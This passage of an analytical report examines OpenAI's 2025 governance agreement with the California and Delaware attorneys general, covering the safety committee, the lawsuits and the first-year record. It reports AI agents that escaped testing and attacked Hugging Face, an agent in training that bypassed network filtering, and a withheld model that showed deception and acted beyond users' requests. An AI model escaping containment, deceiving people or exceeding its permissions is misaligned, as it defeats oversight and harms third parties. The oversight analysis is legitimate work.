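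Bonta could also claim that OpenAI had not met the conditions of his promise not to object. Under paragraph 22, that promise depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him, and the memorandum treats the safety terms as representations he relied on. His claim would be stronger if OpenAI had made a false statement in 2025 than if it broke a promise later. In either case, a judge would be reluctant to undo a transaction that closed in October 2025, especially once members of the public had bought shares.

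### After the Hugging Face attack

Both states came back to OpenAI because of events that did not involve a release. In July 2026, agents running on experimental models got out of OpenAI's testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, and that Hugging Face found the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI told investigators that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

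Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described the subpoena as an attempt to compel more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta's need for a subpoena suggests that he had not learned enough from the meetings under paragraph 18, although subpoenas are a normal way to collect evidence.

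California Attorney General Bonta says the subpoena produced little more information. His lawsuit, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by withholding details of the incidents it knew about. The state says OpenAI handed over public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

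The lawsuit names the Foundation and the PBC as defendants. Its caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public-nuisance statute, but none of the charity laws behind the memorandum. In the first eight paragraphs, Bonta's lawyers do not mention the memorandum or the Safety and Security Committee. They accuse OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety," which is close to what the mission-only rule is meant to prevent.

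Bonta had good reasons to use these laws. They apply to the PBC directly, whether or not it is a party to the memorandum. He does not have to prove what a director was thinking, and he can rely on OpenAI's public statements. For example, Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for.

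They also come with remedies that the memorandum lacks. Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. He also wants the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, any profits from the violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 together. They would owe about $88 million if the judge instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents took in the attack, a figure Headwaters Wire reports from the complaint. The total could be higher if the judge counted every customer whom OpenAI had misled. But any penalty the Foundation paid would come from the charitable assets that Bonta has a duty to protect.

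The court orders would probably matter more than the money, because a judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests and monitors experimental models inside the company, where the committee's power is least certain.

The nuisance claim may be the harder one to win. A public nuisance must interfere with rights that a community or a substantial number of people share, and OpenAI could argue that an attack on one company does not qualify. Bonta's lawyers argue in the complaint that OpenAI's agents have attacked other targets, including foreign governments' health databases, and that a future loss of control could threaten any product that relies on a computer or the internet.

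OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His point about other labs is fair as far as the technology goes, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. Bonta wrote in his November 22 newsletter that the company had "disregarded red flags" (The News International, 2026, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*). The case was then six days old, and the court had not yet tested either side's claims.

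Officials who had no part in the 2025 deal have also acted. Boone reported that at least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm they attribute to ChatGPT. In October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

Delaware has moved more slowly than California. On November 2, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings's department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena could lead to a consumer-protection case like Bonta's, but Jennings could also use what she learns to ask whether the Foundation's directors supervised the PBC as their duty to the mission requires.

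## How have outsiders judged the terms, and what did the first year show?

Several outsiders who judged the terms in late 2025, including some of OpenAI's critics, thought the results would depend on the people applying the terms. By December 2026, OpenAI had added the second Foundation-only director the memorandum required. It had also withheld one model and twice paused training over safety concerns. But it is unclear whether the Safety and Security Committee made any of those decisions, so the public cannot tell whether the committee has ever used its main power.

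### The case for the deal

Jennings defended the deal by saying it put safety before financial interests and kept the nonprofit in control, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Chris Coons, a Democratic senator from Delaware, was "thrilled." He argued in his office's *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) that the deal would better protect Americans from AI's risks while leaving OpenAI flexible enough to compete. Coons was not a neutral judge, since he also praised the deal for strengthening Delaware's position in corporate governance.

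Not For Private Gain had campaigned against the restructuring, which makes its partial approval more persuasive. The coalition still considered the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission," but called it a substantial improvement on the December 2024 proposal. It credited this mainly to the mission-only rule, the committee's approval right and the Foundation's power to appoint the PBC's directors. It also welcomed a requirement that most of those directors be independent of management.

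According to the coalition, the attorneys general now supervise a charity with less control over the business than it had before 2025, but they may watch OpenAI more closely in practice because they meet regularly with its executives and have a list of specific promises to check.

Judgments of the deal depend heavily on what it is compared with. The Foundation lost a great deal relative to the old structure, including a special claim over AGI. OpenAI had once reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. Under the new agreement, Microsoft keeps some commercial rights through 2032, even after AGI arrives. To hold AGI back today, the Foundation would have to use its safety powers or replace the PBC's directors.

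### The main objections, and the best replies

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, likened the Foundation to a corporate foundation that serves its parent company. He called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board tried to do so when it fired Altman in 2023, but his quick return supports Weissman's point more than it refutes it. The best reply is that the Foundation's directors now have a written power over releases, and two attorneys general can ask them how they have used it.

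#### The same people on both boards

When the recapitalization closed, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. "There's a bazillion conflicts of interest here," Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the safety committee needed more independence to work well. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, expected the committee to have a "pretty active role," but wanted to know who would sit on it and how close they were to the company.

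Overlap between the two boards weakens the Foundation's power to remove the PBC's directors, because most of the people who hold that power are PBC directors themselves. The coalition Not For Private Gain worried that the power might then mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cited a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Musk.

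OpenAI's best defense is the mission-only rule, which gives a director the same duty on both boards when the question is about safety, so the two roles should not conflict. Directors who sit on both boards also know the business better than outsiders would. This defense is good on legal duties but weaker on incentives, because a director who is responsible for the PBC's revenue on most questions may find it hard to ignore revenue on safety questions. The attorneys general addressed this mainly by requiring directors with two roles to attend annual training on their duties.

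Some financial pressure would remain even with separate boards. The Foundation's warrant pays out only if the PBC's share price rises steeply, and Not For Private Gain feared that this incentive could bias even the committee toward releasing models quickly.

#### A part-time committee

Not For Private Gain thought it unrealistic to expect the committee's part-time directors to oversee a company with thousands of employees without full-time staff and expert consultants. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and one of the four signatories of the coalition's statement, told the Associated Press he was "cautiously optimistic," particularly if the committee could hire staff.

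Like any board, the safety committee supervises an organization much larger than itself, and arguably it only has to judge safety work, not do it. But a company's audit committee, which is also part-time, normally has an outside auditor to check what management tells it, and the terms give the safety committee nothing similar. The Foundation can call on the PBC's staff and models under paragraph 13, but any staff it borrows would still have their careers at the PBC.

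#### Information from the company

The committee depends on OpenAI for most of what it knows. OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* describes the committee reviewing the safety assessment of the o1 model, receiving regular reports on later models and meeting the company's safety and security teams. Managers could leave problems out of such reports, or may not know about them. OpenAI learned of its own agents' attack in July 2026 from Hugging Face, so the committee could hardly have learned of it sooner from OpenAI's reports.

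Better records would help with oversight. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's long-term goal is a "safety case," a detailed, evidence-backed argument about a system's risks. If the committee received these documents, it could test their assumptions or give them to outside experts. Not For Private Gain wanted the attorneys general to go further and require the committee to record, when it made each important decision, that it had considered only the mission.

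### Five signs to watch for

Not For Private Gain argued in November 2025 that implementation might matter more than the legal terms, and proposed five indicators for the following year:

- directors on both boards take their separate duties seriously
- the Foundation appoints a new, independent director with relevant expertise
- it hires a qualified chief executive who is independent of the PBC, which would rule out Altman
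- it gives the committee real resources, including full-time staff
- OpenAI becomes more open with the public

Most of these go beyond what the memorandum requires, so OpenAI could miss several of them without breaking any promise. The table covers the terms themselves, as of early December 2026.

| Term | California paragraph | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's chair stays off the PBC's board | 10 | Met; Kolter is still chair |
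| Second Foundation-only director within a year | 14 | Met on September 9, 2026 |
| Most PBC directors are independent | 15 | The PBC's own board decides who counts |
| Contract giving the committee an approval right | 9 | Not public |
| Committee can halt a release | 11 | Unclear whether it ever has |
| Public report on the mission at least once a year | 17 | Unclear whether OpenAI has published one |

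The annual report requirement adds to Delaware law, which does not require PBCs to report to the public. If the year runs from the closing, the first report was due by late October 2026. OpenAI has published a good deal about safety since the summer, including *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. But a post about safety practices does not cover the PBC's progress toward its mission, which also includes spreading AI's benefits.

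### The boards after a year

In July 2026, two banking executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. Christiano joined only the Foundation's board in September. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, the Foundation then had 11 directors, nine of whom also sat on the PBC's board. The terms allow this overlap, but OpenAI added two directors with divided duties and only one without, even though critics had objected to the overlap for a year.

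Some directors also have financial interests in companies that deal with OpenAI. The Report Card uses evidence from Musk's lawsuit to describe a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the memorandum. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Adam D'Angelo (a director) personally owned shares in Cerebras. Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI.

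The memorandum requires the PBC to have conflict-of-interest policies but does not ban conflicts, so these interests alone do not violate it. Whether the directors acted properly depends on what they disclosed and whether they stayed out of the decisions. Still, the PBC's board judges its own members' independence, and Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that the board might read the standard too narrowly.

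### The committee and its newest member

O'Brien (2025) reported in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* that the committee had four members shortly after the deal. Kolter was the only one who did not sit on the PBC's board. The others included Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once led US Cyber Command. When Christiano joined in September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation confirmed that Kolter was still chair but did not list the other members. If nobody had left, the committee had five members, and the three who sat on both boards could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

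Kolter told O'Brien that the terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had. He said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met." Paragraph 11 is stronger, since it lets the committee *require* mitigation and halt a release. Kolter may have been speaking loosely, but a committee that thinks of its orders as requests would be easier to ignore. He would not say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

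The committee was no more open after the summer's incidents. By early September 2026, Kolter had not commented on them publicly, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety approach. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) carried TechCrunch's report in Ukrainian. The committee may have good reason to keep some of its discussions secret, since a detailed account of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But that reason doesn't seem to apply to how often it meets, how many staff it has, or how many times it has required changes.

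Christiano's appointment is the best evidence that the Foundation takes the committee seriously. He founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning advanced AI with human interests, and helped develop a standard method for training chatbots from human feedback. Like Kolter, he is a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He has the expertise that Not For Private Gain asked for, but his appointment does not solve the problem of part-time oversight.

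The Report Card suggests that Christiano's appointment looked like a PR move because it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. The timing was convenient, but a company seeking only good publicity would probably have picked someone less outspoken. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining.

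He kept speaking out after he became a director. At a public lecture in November, he gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year AI misalignment would leave people dead, enslaved or otherwise unable to live normally. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) argued that his position at OpenAI undermines such warnings. But someone who believes the danger is real has an obvious reason to want a vote on the committee that can halt releases. His candor shows that he is independent-minded, but it doesn't show that the other members listen to him.

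Christiano asked people to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results," but his committee has so far given outsiders almost nothing they can verify.

### Who withheld GPT-6.1 Astra?

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond users' requests without checking with them.

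Paragraph 11 was written for decisions like this one, but it is unclear who made it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the choice to OpenAI as a whole, and a manager explained it publicly. The committee may have ordered the halt and left Jain to announce it. Or managers may have decided first, perhaps because they expected the committee to object, or without considering the committee at all.

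If managers made the decision alone, it is still good news about OpenAI's safety practices, because the company gave up a planned launch. But it would be little evidence about the attorneys general's terms, which matter most when managers want to release a model and the committee does not.

The earlier release of Astra may be more revealing. In August, OpenAI had early evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its Preparedness Framework. It released Astra around the start of September, weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. According to TechCrunch, the committee has the final say on such releases. If so, it either approved Astra or chose not to stop it, and outsiders do not know what evidence it saw or what conditions it set.

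### Who paused training?

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. A larger pause followed after September 20, when an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network filtering and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. In a report that IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes at length, OpenAI wrote that "we" had decided on the second pause. As with GPT-6.1 Astra, it is unclear whether the committee had any part in either decision.

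When it disclosed the August pause, OpenAI also gave staff a clear role in stopping dangerous runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors must alert the company's safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The teams must then pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is sensible, because no board committee could meet that quickly. The committee could more usefully decide when a paused run may restart, but the memorandum does not clearly give it that power.

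### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in other teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

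The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, noted that OpenAI did not dispute the new division of work and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The main open question is whether anyone still combines the separate assessments into one overall assessment. OpenAI could say that Jain does, but she also has to run the rest of the safety organization.

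The memorandum does not require OpenAI to keep any particular safety team, so the reorganization did not violate it. The reorganization could still weaken the committee, which relies on these teams for much of its information. For example, if the committee receives separate reports on a model's hacking and its ability to improve itself, it may underestimate the danger of a model that is moderately good at the first and also good at the second.

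### How accurate is the Report Card?

The Report Card appeared in October 2026, about a year after the deal. Its authorship is unclear, but it mentions a letter that "we" sent to Bonta in May 2026, so it probably comes from an advocacy group that was already pressing him over OpenAI. It is right about the overlap between the boards and right that Christiano's appointment met the deadline, but its section on safety is less reliable.

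They claim, for instance, that the memorandum requires the Foundation to properly staff and resource the committee, but it has no such clause. Paragraph 13 makes the PBC share staff and other resources with the Foundation, but it does not require the committee to have any staff, let alone a set number. They cite Not For Private Gain, which listed staffing as a sign of good faith, not as a legal duty. Because OpenAI never promised to staff the committee properly, Bonta could not sue it for failing to do so.

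The Report Card also gets the order of events wrong. It says OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team "right before" the Hugging Face attack, but the *Financial Times* put the change weeks after the attack. It omits OpenAI's denial. It also says four safety teams have been dissolved since the restructuring, but elsewhere says the same four were dissolved over roughly two years, which would put some of them before the October 2025 deal.

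The writers' most serious charge is that OpenAI removed safety from its mission during the restructuring, but the recapitalization did not take safety out of the formal mission. They rely on a February 2026 *Fortune* article about the nonprofit's tax filings, which had described AI that safely benefits humanity until a later filing left out "safely." The mission in the PBC's certificate of incorporation is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI had used that wording alongside the filings' wording since at least 2019, and it never contained "safely." The certificate also added a rule about safety decisions that OpenAI had not had before.

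The omission of "safely" from the certificate still matters somewhat. Under the mission-only rule, the PBC's directors have to read safety into the phrase "benefits all of humanity." Most people would agree that a dangerous model does not benefit humanity, but a director who wanted to release one could argue that its benefits outweighed the danger. That argument would be harder to make if the certificate said "safely."
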